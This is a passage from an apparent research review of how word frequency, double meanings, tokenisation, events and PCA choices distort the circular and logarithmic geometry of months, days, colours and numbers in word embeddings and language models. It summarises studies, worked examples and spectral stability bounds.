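A model that reproduced either column perfectly would look badly distorted when measured against the other.

English colour words are also unevenly spread across hues. Of the eight basic terms other than black, white and grey, five (red, orange, yellow, brown and pink) are warm, and only green and blue are clearly cool. A loop through these words would be crowded on the warm side even if the model gave every word the right hue.

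Cyclic-shift symmetry has no clear meaning for colour words, because one step around the loop is a different angle at each word. If the normalised co-occurrence of two colour words depended only on the angle between their hues, the words would lie on an exact circle, but with the same uneven gaps as the hues. PCA could also make their radii uneven, since the plane it picks depends on where the points are crowded together. A deviation would be evidence of a frequency effect only if it remained after we accounted for the uneven spacing of the hues and correlated with word counts.

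### Colour words in models

Modell and colleagues found a colour loop in the OpenAI text-embedding model that they also tested on calendar dates. They used sentences such as "The color of the object is" followed by a colour name, with names from a large online survey. They left out pale and very bright colours, and names that did not obviously refer to a colour, such as those of fruits and gemstones. In three principal components, the remaining names form a bent loop in the order of the standard colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. But the names also differ in lightness and vividness, so we can't tell from the bends how evenly the model spaces the hues.

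In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied why some colour words fit human perception better than others. They compared how BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which predate today's chatbots, represent 18 common English colour words with where those words fall in CIELAB. To place the words in CIELAB, they used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, and averaged the positions of the samples that people used each word for. For the models, they averaged each word's vector over the same 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", changing only the colour.

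They then compared how the two spaces rank pairs of words by similarity, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences. The word embedding method fastText scored 0.23, and simple lists of PMI values scored up to 0.17. BERT's match is modest, and co-occurrence statistics can produce much of it without a large language model.

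Warm colours matched CIELAB better than cool ones on average. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a 2017 finding by Gibson and colleagues that people communicate warm colours more efficiently across languages. Gibson and colleagues explain that finding by proposing that the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool. The results for individual words don't fit a simple frequency effect. Violet, orange and purple were among the better-matched words. In a second test, samples that people mostly called green or blue did worse than the rest, although green and blue are much more common words than violet in ordinary English.

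Abdou and colleagues fitted a regression to predict how well each word matched CIELAB, entering log frequency first as a control and then checking which other properties improved the prediction. Words that describe a wider variety of nouns matched better. They also report that words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched worse, but this result is hard to interpret. They measured fixed phrasing with an entropy that is low when a word has only a few regular partners, and the negative coefficient they report supports their reading only if they reversed the sign of the entropy. They do not discuss the effect of frequency itself alongside these results, so the regression shows that context matters beyond frequency, but not whether frequency matters too.

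Even a clear frequency coefficient would leave the shape of the loop uncertain, because the score compares distances in all three dimensions of CIELAB, including lightness. A word could score badly because the model represents the colour's lightness inaccurately, even if its hue is in the right place.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) extended the comparison to newer models and more languages. It used about 8,500 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and about 21,000 more creative ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". Its score compares the model's table of similarities with the corresponding table for CIELAB, and equals 1 if the two have the same pattern.

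The match with CIELAB was weak. On both sets of descriptions, it peaked between layers 0 and 6 and had dropped by about 80 percent by the final layer. When the researchers took repeated samples of 122 English descriptions, the average peak in five text-only models was between 0.20 and 0.26. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the peak came at layer 0, in the fixed embeddings, where the theory of word embeddings applies more directly than in later layers.

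Different languages matched each other much better than any of them matched perception. Across six models, agreement between languages was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour more than how colours look. If so, the loop should deviate from CIELAB whatever the word frequencies are.

They also found that peak scores were much higher for descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red" (0.31 to 0.41), than for those without one, such as "dull teal" (0.07 to 0.10). Basic terms are usually more common, so frequency could contribute. But the descriptions without a basic term include phrases like "shark skin", which are mainly about something other than colour. Because the researchers split the descriptions by vocabulary, their result can't separate these explanations. Comparing equally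 basic terms with different frequencies would test the effect of frequency more directly.

### How uneven are number frequencies?

Numbers are a better test case because they vary far more in frequency than the months do. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, and round numbers are more common than their neighbours. Dehaene and Mehler reported both patterns in 1992 for number words in several languages, with local peaks at numbers such as 10, 20, 50 and 100.

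Benford's law describes a related pattern in the first digits of numbers. In many collections of data, the probability that a number starts with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the leading digit is 1 in 30.1 percent of numbers, 2 in 17.6 percent and 9 in 4.6 percent. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that digits in a 22.4-terabyte corpus for training open language models follow this law closely.

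Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about 6 million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The frequency of n fell roughly as 1/n^0.77, so a number ten times as large was about a sixth as common. The frequencies of first digits were within one or two percentage points of what Benford's law predicts. A pure power law with this exponent doesn't fully explain that pattern, because it would produce a leading 1 only about 26 percent of the time, less than Benford's law predicts. Extra mentions of 10 and 100 may account for part of the difference.

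Models reproduce this imbalance in their answers. Shao and colleagues wrote arithmetic questions whose correct answers contain all ten digits equally often. Mistral-7B often used the digit 1 more than 12 percent of the time and used 8 and 9 too rarely. When an answer was wrong, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small. The researchers traced most of the bias to a small group of neurons in the later layers, and removing some of these neurons partly corrected it. These results are evidence about which digit a model outputs when it is uncertain, and a model could have this bias and still space the digits evenly in its earlier layers.

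### Last-digit circles

Language models represent numbers in at least two ways. One is cyclic and depends on the last digit, so 19 is close to 29. Another is an open scale of magnitude, on which 19 is close to 20. Both can exist in the same vector, in different directions, and word frequency could affect each differently.

To find the cyclic part, we can order the number tokens from 0 to 999 and look for patterns in their embeddings that repeat every T numbers. A sine and a cosine with period 10 place the numbers on a circle by last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 share a point and adding 1 moves 36 degrees around the circle. Period 5 gives a similar circle for remainders after division by 5. A pattern with period 2 only alternates between even and odd numbers, like the unpaired mode of the months.

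A circle like this is useful for addition because adding a number becomes a rotation. On the last-digit circle, 7 is at 252 degrees, and adding 5 turns it by another 180. This gives 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, where 2, the last digit of 12, is. Nanda and colleagues found such rotations in 2023 in small transformers trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Later studies, including one by Kantamneni and Tegmark in 2025, described addition mechanisms based on periodic features in large language models.

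Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong patterns at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. They found the same peaks without using a model, in the raw counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

A preference for round numbers can explain all three peaks. Suppose every multiple of 10 gets the same number of extra mentions and no other number does. This pattern is the sum of equally strong waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The peak at period 2 therefore doesn't require even numbers in general to be more common than odd ones. Extra mentions of the other multiples of 5 would strengthen periods 5 and 2.5 relative to the rest.

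#### Can counts alone produce the pattern?

Fu and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In one version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, which removed the numbers' connection with the surrounding text and with one another. The peaks remained nearly the same.

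They also trained a linear classifier to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Training data | Score for last digit |
| --- | --- |
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible at a time | 40.3 |
| Numbers replaced with a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random by frequency | Chance level |

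All five models had similar peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the last one had no usable information about the last digit. Frequency is therefore enough to cause the peaks, but separating the ten possible last digits depends on which words and numbers occur together.

A frequency direction can only arrange numbers along a line, because each number has one frequency. Round numbers would lie towards one end, which would create a peak at period 10, but there would be no reason for 13 and 17 to be apart. A circle needs a sine and a cosine along two different directions, and one frequency per number can't provide both.

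Fu and colleagues also prove that a large peak does not guarantee that the last digits are separable. The peak measures how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, but not how much numbers with the same last digit differ. Suppose we place each number on a line at its last digit plus 100 times its number of tens. The averages for last digits 3 and 4 are then 1 apart, but 13 and 23 are 100 apart, so no simple set of cut-off points can sort the numbers by last digit. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, had much the same problem in their experiments. Its period-10 peak was larger than the transformer's, but the classifier did no better than chance.

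This experiment is stronger evidence of causation than any comparison of existing models, because the researchers kept the frequencies and removed everything else. However, they did not train a model on text in which all numbers are equally common, so we don't know whether the peaks would disappear without the frequency differences, or how much those differences contribute to the peaks in a normal model.

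A last-digit circle can form without the number frequencies of ordinary text, although how numbers are split into tokens matters. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums with numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into blocks of up to three digits. These sums lacked the human preference for round numbers, but the same peaks appeared, and a projection onto a circle identified the last digit 84 percent of the time. With shorter sums, where every number was a single token, a projection identified it 11 percent of the time.

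None of these results shows how uneven the circles are. If a frequency direction lay partly in the plane of the last-digit circle, it should mainly displace the point for 0, and perhaps the point for 5. Fu and colleagues measured peak strength and classifier accuracy rather than radii or gaps. Their circle plots place every number at the same distance from the centre by construction, which would hide any difference in radius.

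### The logarithmic scale

The magnitude scale runs from small numbers to large ones rather than in a circle. Distortion on this scale would mean that equal differences between numbers have unequal lengths in the model's representation.

Cacioli tested 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. He put each number into five sentences, averaged its vectors and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. In every layer from 16 onwards in both models, logarithmic spacing, which puts 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200, fitted the distances better than linear spacing. In the layers of Llama with the clearest pattern, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 percent for linear spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, but the fit was weaker than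 in the other two models.

His explanation is efficient coding, the idea from neuroscience that a system with limited capacity should use more of it to distinguish common values than rare ones. In the simplest version, the distance between two numbers on the scale is proportional to how often the numbers between them occur. If the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n, the numbers from 10 to 20 are together about as common as those from 100 to 200, so both ranges get the same length and the scale is logarithmic.

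The measured frequency exponent was 0.77 rather than 1. Under the simplest efficient-coding rule, adding up frequencies of 1/n^0.77 gives positions proportional to n^0.23, so the stretch from 100 to 1,000 should be 2.8 times as long as the stretch from 1 to 10. Cacioli's fitted exponent for the positions was about 0.01, which makes the two stretches almost equal. With this rule, the number frequencies alone therefore predict less compression than he found. He argues that a more general theory predicts approximately logarithmic spacing for any frequency exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. He also suggests that models compress large numbers more strongly than people do because they must fit many other features into the same space. The bending of the curve might contribute too, since straight-line distances grow more slowly than distances along the curve.

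Frequency could also explain logarithmic spacing more simply, without efficient coding. If frequency falls as a power of n, log frequency is a linear function of log n. A model with only a frequency direction would therefore space the numbers logarithmically, apart from the round ones. Logarithmic spacing isn't enough to show whether the model represents size or frequency, because both would produce nearly the same spacing.

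Cacioli's control experiment is evidence against this explanation. He chose 26 nouns whose probabilities in the model matched those of the numbers. If frequency created the scale, the nouns should line up by frequency too. The distances between the nouns correlated only weakly with differences in frequency rank (0.04 to 0.17) and more strongly with differences in meaning (0.41 to 0.66). This rules out frequency as the main influence on distances between words in general. But nouns differ in meaning much more than numbers do, and those differences could hide a frequency direction that would be visible among numbers.

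Mistral's results are another reason to doubt that token frequency explains the logarithmic spacing. Mistral splits numbers into single digits, and Cacioli recorded the vector at the last digit, which is 0 for 16 of the 26 numbers. Mistral's spacing is also logarithmic, even though the frequency of the token "0" cannot separate 20 from 700. The frequency of the whole number could still matter, since the model has already processed the earlier digits.

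Round numbers could separate the effects of size and frequency. If frequency determined the positions, 100 should sit closer to the small numbers than 99 does. Cacioli's list can't test this, because every number on it above 9 is a multiple of 5. The list also hides most of the last-digit circle, since all multiples of 10 share one point on it. His results are therefore compatible with the circles Fu and colleagues describe, but don't show how frequency affects those circles.

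Cacioli calls his evidence correlational because he did not change the number frequencies and train a new model. He counted numbers in OpenWebText rather than in the unreleased training data of Llama and Mistral. He also found logarithmic spacing for durations, such as "5 minutes", and physical distances, but he counted only integers, so the efficient-coding explanation remains untested for these quantities.

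Tests of how well models handle numbers are even less direct. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 text-embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. A model passed if the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's vector than the wrong answer's was. Average accuracy across all number formats was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

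Some of the differences are in the direction we would expect if frequency affected accuracy. Average accuracy was 55.9 percent for one-digit integers and 50.0 percent for four-digit ones, which are rarer. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 61.0 percent on round two-digit numbers such as 80, and 55.1 percent on two-digit numbers in general. But four-digit numbers are also longer, and round two-digit numbers are easier to distinguish because they differ by at least 10. The scores are so close to chance that even if models did no better on common numbers than on rare ones, this would be weak evidence against a frequency effect on the vectors.

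## What besides frequency distorts these shapes?

Factors other than frequency can move a word off its circle. Several of these factors also make the word more common, so frequency and distortion can be correlated even when frequency itself has no effect.

### The two meanings of "May"

May is the example most easily mistaken for a frequency effect. In text8, Storan and colleagues counted 19,115 occurrences of "may", about six times as many as for a typical month. When they kept only the uses as a month, 3,129 remained, which is a typical count. Karkada and colleagues found that May lies off the circle in their Wikipedia word vectors, and they attribute this to its other meaning, as in "it may rain". They had lowercased the corpus, so the month and the verb were the same word.

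May is the most common "month" in the unfiltered text8 counts and is also badly displaced, so any correlation between these months' displacement and their counts would depend almost entirely on this one word. The gap between May and the other eleven months accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance in log frequency.

A small calculation shows how the second meaning could move the point. Suppose the month of May co-occurs with April five times as often as chance would predict, while the verb co-occurs with April exactly as often as chance. Only 16.4 percent of the occurrences are the month, so the combined ratio is

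0.164 × 5 + 0.836 × 1 = 1.656

The entry of M* drops from 1.33 to 0.49. For a more distant month with a ratio of 2, it drops from 0.67 to 0.15. If all of May's entries shrank by the same factor, May would keep its angle in the plane of the other months but move towards the centre. It would also lose much of the component that all months share, which would take it out of the plane. In a plot, this could look as if common words generally lie closer to the centre.

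Removing the verb "may" from text8 raised the average cosine between the months' actual and predicted positions from 0.90 to 0.96. The filter changed both how often "may" appears and its contexts. In the theory, frequency alone does not change M*, from which Storan and colleagues computed their vectors, so the improvement must come from removing the verb's contexts. If May accounted for the whole improvement, its cosine would have risen by about 0.7.

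Karkada and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. When they gave it only the names of the months, May was off the circle in every layer. When they used sentences of the form "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the vectors passed through the layers. The model and its training data were the same both times, so the frequency of "May" can't explain why the two results differ. Frequency could still contribute to the distortion for the bare name, if added context lets later layers correct for it.

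Double meanings can also hide a shape completely. Storan and colleagues tested whether the names of stars and constellations co-occur more when the objects are closer together in the sky. In text8, the correlation between M* and the cosine of the angle between two objects was only 0.01. They explain that other meanings of the names dominate the counts, as they would for "Cancer" or "Phoenix". In four stargazing guides, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45, even though text8 is 130 times as long as the four guides combined. The contrast is partly due to selection, because they chose the guides from 24 astronomy books by testing for this same correlation.

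The guides also illustrate how to check for sampling noise. Their word vectors matched positions on the sky with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the activations of Mistral Large 2. Storan and colleagues assumed that the true co-occurrences depended only on angle, then simulated random counts for a corpus of the same size. Vectors from the simulated corpora matched the sky about as poorly as the real ones, and they needed roughly 32 to 64 times as much text to reach 0.92. The same method could show how uneven noise alone would make a ring of months.

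### Wars and other events

The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues describe as a weak break in time symmetry. They attribute the kinks to certain Wikipedia articles. These articles make the war years more common, but they also change which years appear together.

Suppose any two nearby years co-occur 30 times, where chance would predict 10. The ratio is 3 and the entry of M* is 1.0. Now add articles about a war that double the number of mentions of each war year:

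| Pair | Expected by chance | Observed | Ratio | Entry of M* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two nearby years before the articles are added | 10 | 30 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Two war years | 40 | 180 | 4.5 | 1.27 |
| A war year and a nearby peacetime year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.40 |

In this invented example, the new articles often mention several war years together but rarely mention peacetime years. The war years therefore move closer to one another and away from the years just before and after the war, which puts a kink in the curve at both ends of the war. If the extra mentions had appeared in the same contexts as the old ones, both ratios would have stayed at 3 and the curve would have had no kink.

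Researchers could test this explanation by training one set of vectors without the articles about the wars and another after deleting mentions of the war years at random. If the events cause the kinks, the kinks should disappear only in the first set. Karkada and colleagues did neither, so their explanation rests on the dates of the kinks and the number of articles.

Holidays could have the same effect on a calendar. In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words and obtained a closed curve of 365 dates with the predicted overall shape. A local kink near 25 December would be easier to see on this curve than on a ring of twelve months. However, Karkada and colleagues report the overall match rather than the positions of individual holidays.

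### How names split into tokens

Gemma 2 2B tokenizes each digit of a year separately. Karkada and colleagues gave it prompts such as "In the year 1735" and recorded the vector at the final token, which is "5" for 1735, 1835 and 1935. Years that share their last digit or last two digits had similar vectors, so the Gram matrix had bright stripes off its diagonal.

These stripes change the shape of the curve but don't necessarily break its symmetry. Two years share their last two digits exactly when the gap between them is a multiple of 100. If the extra similarity is the same for all such pairs, it still depends only on distance, and the kernel has additional peaks.

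If writers mention round years more often, that would also produce a pattern that repeats every ten years, so the repetition alone does not show whether tokenisation or frequency is responsible. Frequency would mainly separate years ending in 0 from the rest, whereas shared tokens should also make 1733 and 1833 similar. The Wikipedia word vectors offer another comparison because they treat each year as one word.

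The number of tokens in a name can also create a separate direction, as it did for two-token state names such as West Virginia in Gemma 2 2B. In other sets of words, such a direction could easily be mistaken for a frequency direction, because tokenisers tend to give common words a single token and split rare ones. Comparing only names with the same number of tokens would remove this confusion.

Tokenisation is an unlikely cause of the uneven circle of days in Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and colleagues checked that all seven names are single tokens there, as they are in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. A circle of months can also form without splitting words into pieces. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 16,000 whole words to list the words that had already appeared in a text. Its output vectors for the months formed an ordered circle, but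 we can't tell from this result how even the circle was.

### Weekends, seasons and holidays

Days and months differ in meaning as well as in their position in the cycle. Most people work on Tuesday and have Sunday off, and Christmas falls in December. Gupta and colleagues print excerpts of web text that include a statement by the head of an industry association on a Thursday and a foreign ministry briefing on a Tuesday, both less usual on a Sunday. A model that learns such differences should not treat the days as interchangeable, even if their names are equally common.

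Words can carry extra meanings without distorting the circle. In an appendix, Karkada and colleagues add yes-or-no attributes, such as gender or royalty, to their model of seasonal words. They assume the attributes affect co-occurrence independently of the season, and that words exist for every combination of season and attributes. Each attribute then gets its own direction, perpendicular to the seasonal circle, and the circle stays exact.

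The weekend does not fit these assumptions. Saturday exists only as a weekend day and Wednesday only as a working day, so the attribute is tied to position in the week. Suppose we give each day a value a_j, which is high for Saturday and Sunday and low for the other five days, with an average of zero. A weekend direction then changes the Gram matrix by

E_ij = β² a_i a_j

where β sets the strength. This is the same formula as for a shared frequency direction, with a_j in place of log frequency. If Saturday and Sunday were equally common, and more common than the five working days, which were also equally common, the two patterns would be identical. No measurement of the ring's shape could then distinguish them.

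About 65 percent of the weekend pattern's squared weight lies on the once-a-week wave, so the pattern mainly stretches the ring along the axis that points to the weekend. In the invented week from the first section, a weekend direction with a total spread of 0.2 would make the ring about 5 percent longer along that axis than along the other.

Words other than the names of days could distinguish the two explanations. If the direction represents frequency, it should separate common words from rare ones even when they have nothing to do with leisure or work. If it represents the weekend, it should separate words such as "picnic" and "office" even when they are equally common. Changing only the day in a sentence is not enough to tell the explanations apart, because this controls for the rest of the sentence but not for what the model learned about each day during training.

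### Prompts, planes and outliers

The prompts affect which principal components contain the ring. When Engels and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B calendar sums, the ring was on the first two components in many layers, rather than the second and third. In Gupta and colleagues' prompts with clock times, the time dominated the first component, but 99.8 percent of the variation between hours was outside the plane of the ring. Those prompts therefore changed the ring's rank among the components without distorting it much.

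The shape also depends on where in the prompt researchers record the vector. Llama gives the seven day names 73.9 percent of the next-token probability at the end of a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", but only 2.1 percent at the end of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". A ring measured at the end of the question may therefore reflect a preference for certain answers, including common ones, while a ring measured at the word "Monday" reflects how the model represents a day it has just read.

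Researchers' choice of plots can also make rings seem more regular than they are. Michaud, who co-wrote the paper with Engels, wrote in an online comment that the search meant looking at thousands of panels of PCA plots. The paper shows the components on which the circle was clearest. This is a reasonable way to find circles, but it favours round ones, so the published examples may understate how uneven such features usually are.

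Even with good prompts, a single unusual word can distort the whole plot because PCA tilts the plane towards that word. If we take an even ring of months and move May perpendicular to the ring's plane by one ring radius, May appears about 22 percent further from the centre in the PCA plot (with the exponential kernel at s = 0.25), although its position within the original plane has not changed. If we move it by about 2.6 radii, the difference between May and the other months has as much total spread as either axis of the ring. For a ring of the seven days of the week, the same happens at about two radii.

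Karkada and colleagues avoided this problem in their main plots of word vectors by calculating the principal components without May, then projecting May onto the plane of the other eleven months. Researchers could also leave out each month in turn. If one word is responsible, removing it should change the plot much more than removing any other, whereas a smooth frequency effect should not depend so heavily on a single month.

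### Rival causes compared

Most of these causes can produce a pattern that looks like an effect of frequency, so measuring a ring's shape is rarely enough to identify the cause.

| Cause | Expected signature | Overlap with frequency | Test that separates them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double meaning | One word leaves the circle and returns when the context makes its meaning clear | Strong, because the second meaning raises the count | Treat each meaning as a separate word |
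| Events | Kinks at known dates, with neighbouring dates moving as a group | Strong, because writers also mention these dates more often | Remove articles about the event, then compare with deleting mentions of the dates at random |
| Shared digit tokens | Similarity that repeats every 10 or 100 years | Partial, because a preference for round numbers also repeats every ten | Look for the same similarity among years that don't end in 0 |
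| Number of tokens | A direction that separates short token sequences from long ones | Strong, because rare names split more often | Compare names with the same number of tokens |
| Weekends, seasons and holidays | A stretched ring, or a direction that separates groups such as weekend and working days | Complete if log frequency follows the same pattern | Check whether the direction sorts unrelated words by meaning or by frequency |
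| Prompt choice | Positions or components that change with the sentence | Partial, because common words can occur in different contexts from rare ones | Use the same sentences and token position for every word |
| One outlier | A PCA plane that tilts towards one word | Strong if that word is also the most or least common | Recalculate the plane without each word in turn |
| Sampling noise | Shifts in random directions that differ between samples of text | Partial, because rare words move further | Compare separate halves of the corpus, or simulate counts from a symmetric table |

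## Why do the circles survive large changes in the counts?

The circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every statistic linking one month to another in English Wikipedia, although a second meaning is enough to push May off the circle. A month's position depends on its co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, and the other months contribute only a small part of it. This also limits how far unequal frequencies among the twelve names could distort the circle.

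### Removing the links between months

Karkada and colleagues took M* for 25,000 words and set P_ij equal to P_i P_j for every pair of months, including each month paired with itself. This set 144 entries of M* to zero, as if a mention of March made a nearby mention of April no more likely than chance, and left the other 625 million or so unchanged. The researchers then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and their Gram matrix closely matched the removed entries. As in their main plots, the researchers left out May when they calculated the principal components.

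The experiment edited the table rather than the text, although the paper's abstract describes it as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting sentences would also have changed how often each month occurs and how often it appears near other words. The edit changed neither, so the experiment tests how much the circle depends on month-month statistics but does not directly test the effect of frequency.

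In a second experiment, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, and again set the counts between months to zero. The months came out in the right order, this time with May included in the PCA. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with a larger set, the numbers "one" to "seventeen", the order was wrong, so the added words have to be seasonal.

To find seasonal words, Karkada and colleagues measured each word's affinity with the twelve month vectors and treated the affinities as pulls towards twelve points on a clock face. The pulls roughly cancel for a word with no season, but add up to a strong pull towards December and January for a winter word. The 100 words with the strongest net pull gave a very accurate reconstruction. Because this method uses the month vectors, it picks words already known to carry the seasonal pattern. The ten-word result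 therefore shows only that a few well-chosen words can be enough.

The researchers also varied the number of helper words, H. They aligned the reconstructed months with the originals as closely as possible and measured the remaining error. With helpers from the seasonal list, the error fell roughly as 1/√H, so halving the error takes four times as many helpers. Helpers chosen at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

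### Each month's position is a sum over many words

The definition of an eigenvector explains these results. If v is an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue λ, its value for word i is

v_i = (1/λ) Σ_j M*_ij v_j

where the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. On a wave that separates winter from summer, "ski" has a positive value and "beach" a negative one. December gets a positive value because it co-occurs with "ski" more than with "beach". Only twelve terms in December's sum come from months, so setting them to zero leaves most of the sum in place.

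The formula also suggests a reason for the 1/√H rate. Each helper word has some associations unrelated to the season, as "ski" does with particular countries, and these introduce errors. If the errors are independent across helper words, their average shrinks as 1/√H. This explanation is plausible but untested.

May gets much less protection because its use as a verb changes how often it co-occurs with words across the whole vocabulary, which changes nearly every term in its sum. So the circle can survive a large change to the links between months, but May can still move off it because its links to all the other words have changed.

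An invented example shows how the number of seasonal words matters. Suppose the entry of M* for two seasonal words is the cosine of the angle between their times of year. The entry is 1 for words with the same date, 0 for words three months apart and −1 for words six months apart. The vocabulary contains only the twelve months and H helper words spread evenly over the year, and the embeddings keep only the two strongest dimensions.

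| Helper words | Months as a share of all seasonal words | Circle's radius after removing the links between months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 55% | 64% of the original |
| 120 | 9% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

The months stay evenly spaced in every row, and only the size of the circle changes. Ten helpers are enough to preserve the order, as in the Wikipedia experiment. Real helper words are noisier and less evenly spread, so a real circle would become uneven as well as change size.

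### Large gaps protect the eigenvectors

Karkada and colleagues generalize this with their model of seasonal words. With N such words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, because each sums contributions from N words. The gaps between the eigenvalues of different circles also grow in proportion to N. In the invented example, the sine and cosine both have an eigenvalue of N/2, and all other eigenvalues are zero.

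The change to the months sets a 12-by-12 block of M* to zero, and its size does not grow with the vocabulary size N. We measure that size as the greatest length the change can give a vector of length 1. Since the entries of M* lie between −2 and 2, the size is at most 24.

Two theorems relate this size to the effect on the circle. Weyl's inequality says that no eigenvalue moves by more than the size of the change. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors turn. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the gaps in the original matrix. For a single eigenvector,

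sine of the angle ≤ 2 × (size of the change) / (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue)

A ring's sine and cosine share an eigenvalue, so the theorem treats them as a plane and uses the gap between their eigenvalue and the others. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares this gap to the strength of a signal, and the change in the matrix to noise. More seasonal words strengthen the signal, while the noise from editing 144 entries stays the same.

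With 120 helpers, the change in the example has size 6 and the gap is 66. Weyl's inequality allows the eigenvalue to fall from 66 to 60, but it falls only to 65.5. The version of the theorem for a plane allows the plane to turn by about 15 degrees, but it turns by only 1.4 degrees. The bounds guarantee that the circle is stable, but they greatly overestimate the effect of the change.

Karkada and colleagues prove stability for a fixed number of dimensions as N becomes very large. They don't use their bounds to estimate the error for Wikipedia, where the 1,000 dimensions include many weaker eigenvectors with smaller gaps. Their argument is therefore strongest for the leading seasonal waves, which determine the visible circle.

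Word analogies are robust for a similar reason. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models words as combinations of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Eight attributes give 256 possible words, but their PMI matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues because all the words share the same few attributes. These eigenvalues also grow with the number of words. In this model, analogies survive the removal of co-occurrences between the words in the analogy.

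Karkada and colleagues' combined model has a word for every combination of season and attributes. Each new attribute doubles both the vocabulary and the seasonal eigenvalues.

### What this implies for unequal frequencies

None of these experiments changed how common the months are, so their implications for frequency are inferences. The main inference is that an imbalance confined to the counts linking the twelve month names to each other should have little effect on the circle when the embeddings have a moderate number of dimensions.

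Suppose something strengthens the links among winter months and among summer months by up to 0.2, and weakens the links between the two groups by up to the same amount. If the embeddings reproduced the link between every pair of months exactly, the circle would become an ellipse 9.5 percent longer along the axis from winter to summer. If they keep only the two strongest dimensions, the shape depends on how many seasonal words there are and how many of them the change affects.

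| Helper words | Stretch if only the links between months change | Stretch if the links between all seasonal words change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| 120 | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% |

With 120 helpers, the missing part of the distortion lies along another eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is 1.1, compared with 66 for the main wave. The months show the full 9.5 percent distortion only if the embeddings have enough dimensions to include eigenvectors with eigenvalues that small. An imbalance in the month-month entries should therefore matter more in embeddings with very many dimensions.

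In Karkada and colleagues' maps of US states, their low-dimensional word embeddings reflected the states' geography more faithfully than the other models they plotted. This fits the idea that fewer dimensions filter out irregularities, but the models also differed in kind, so the comparison does not show that the number of dimensions caused the difference.

An imbalance across a whole season's vocabulary could still matter, as the last column of the table shows. It changes the links between all N seasonal words, so its size grows with N just as the gaps do, and adding more words doesn't protect against it. For example, a corpus with many articles about Christmas would contain more mentions of "carol", "snow" and "gifts" as well as December, in contexts that may differ from those of summer words.

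Frequency can also affect the vectors through the weights in the training loss. If the weights have the form g_i g_j, every term that links December to another word contains December's factor. When the other vectors are fixed, this factor multiplies all those terms equally and does not change the best position for December. Apart from December's term with itself, its frequency matters only through its effect on the other words' vectors, and December is one of many seasonal words that influence them. But if all winter words are common, the factors for many words change together and can shift the shared wave. More dimensions would reduce this effect.

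Dimensions may also be scarce in language models. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, or about nine per thousand tokens, compared with 40 per thousand words in the removal experiment. But a transformer does much more than factorise a table of word pairs, and Karkada and colleagues did not repeat the removal experiment by retraining a language model.

### How limited dimension favours circles

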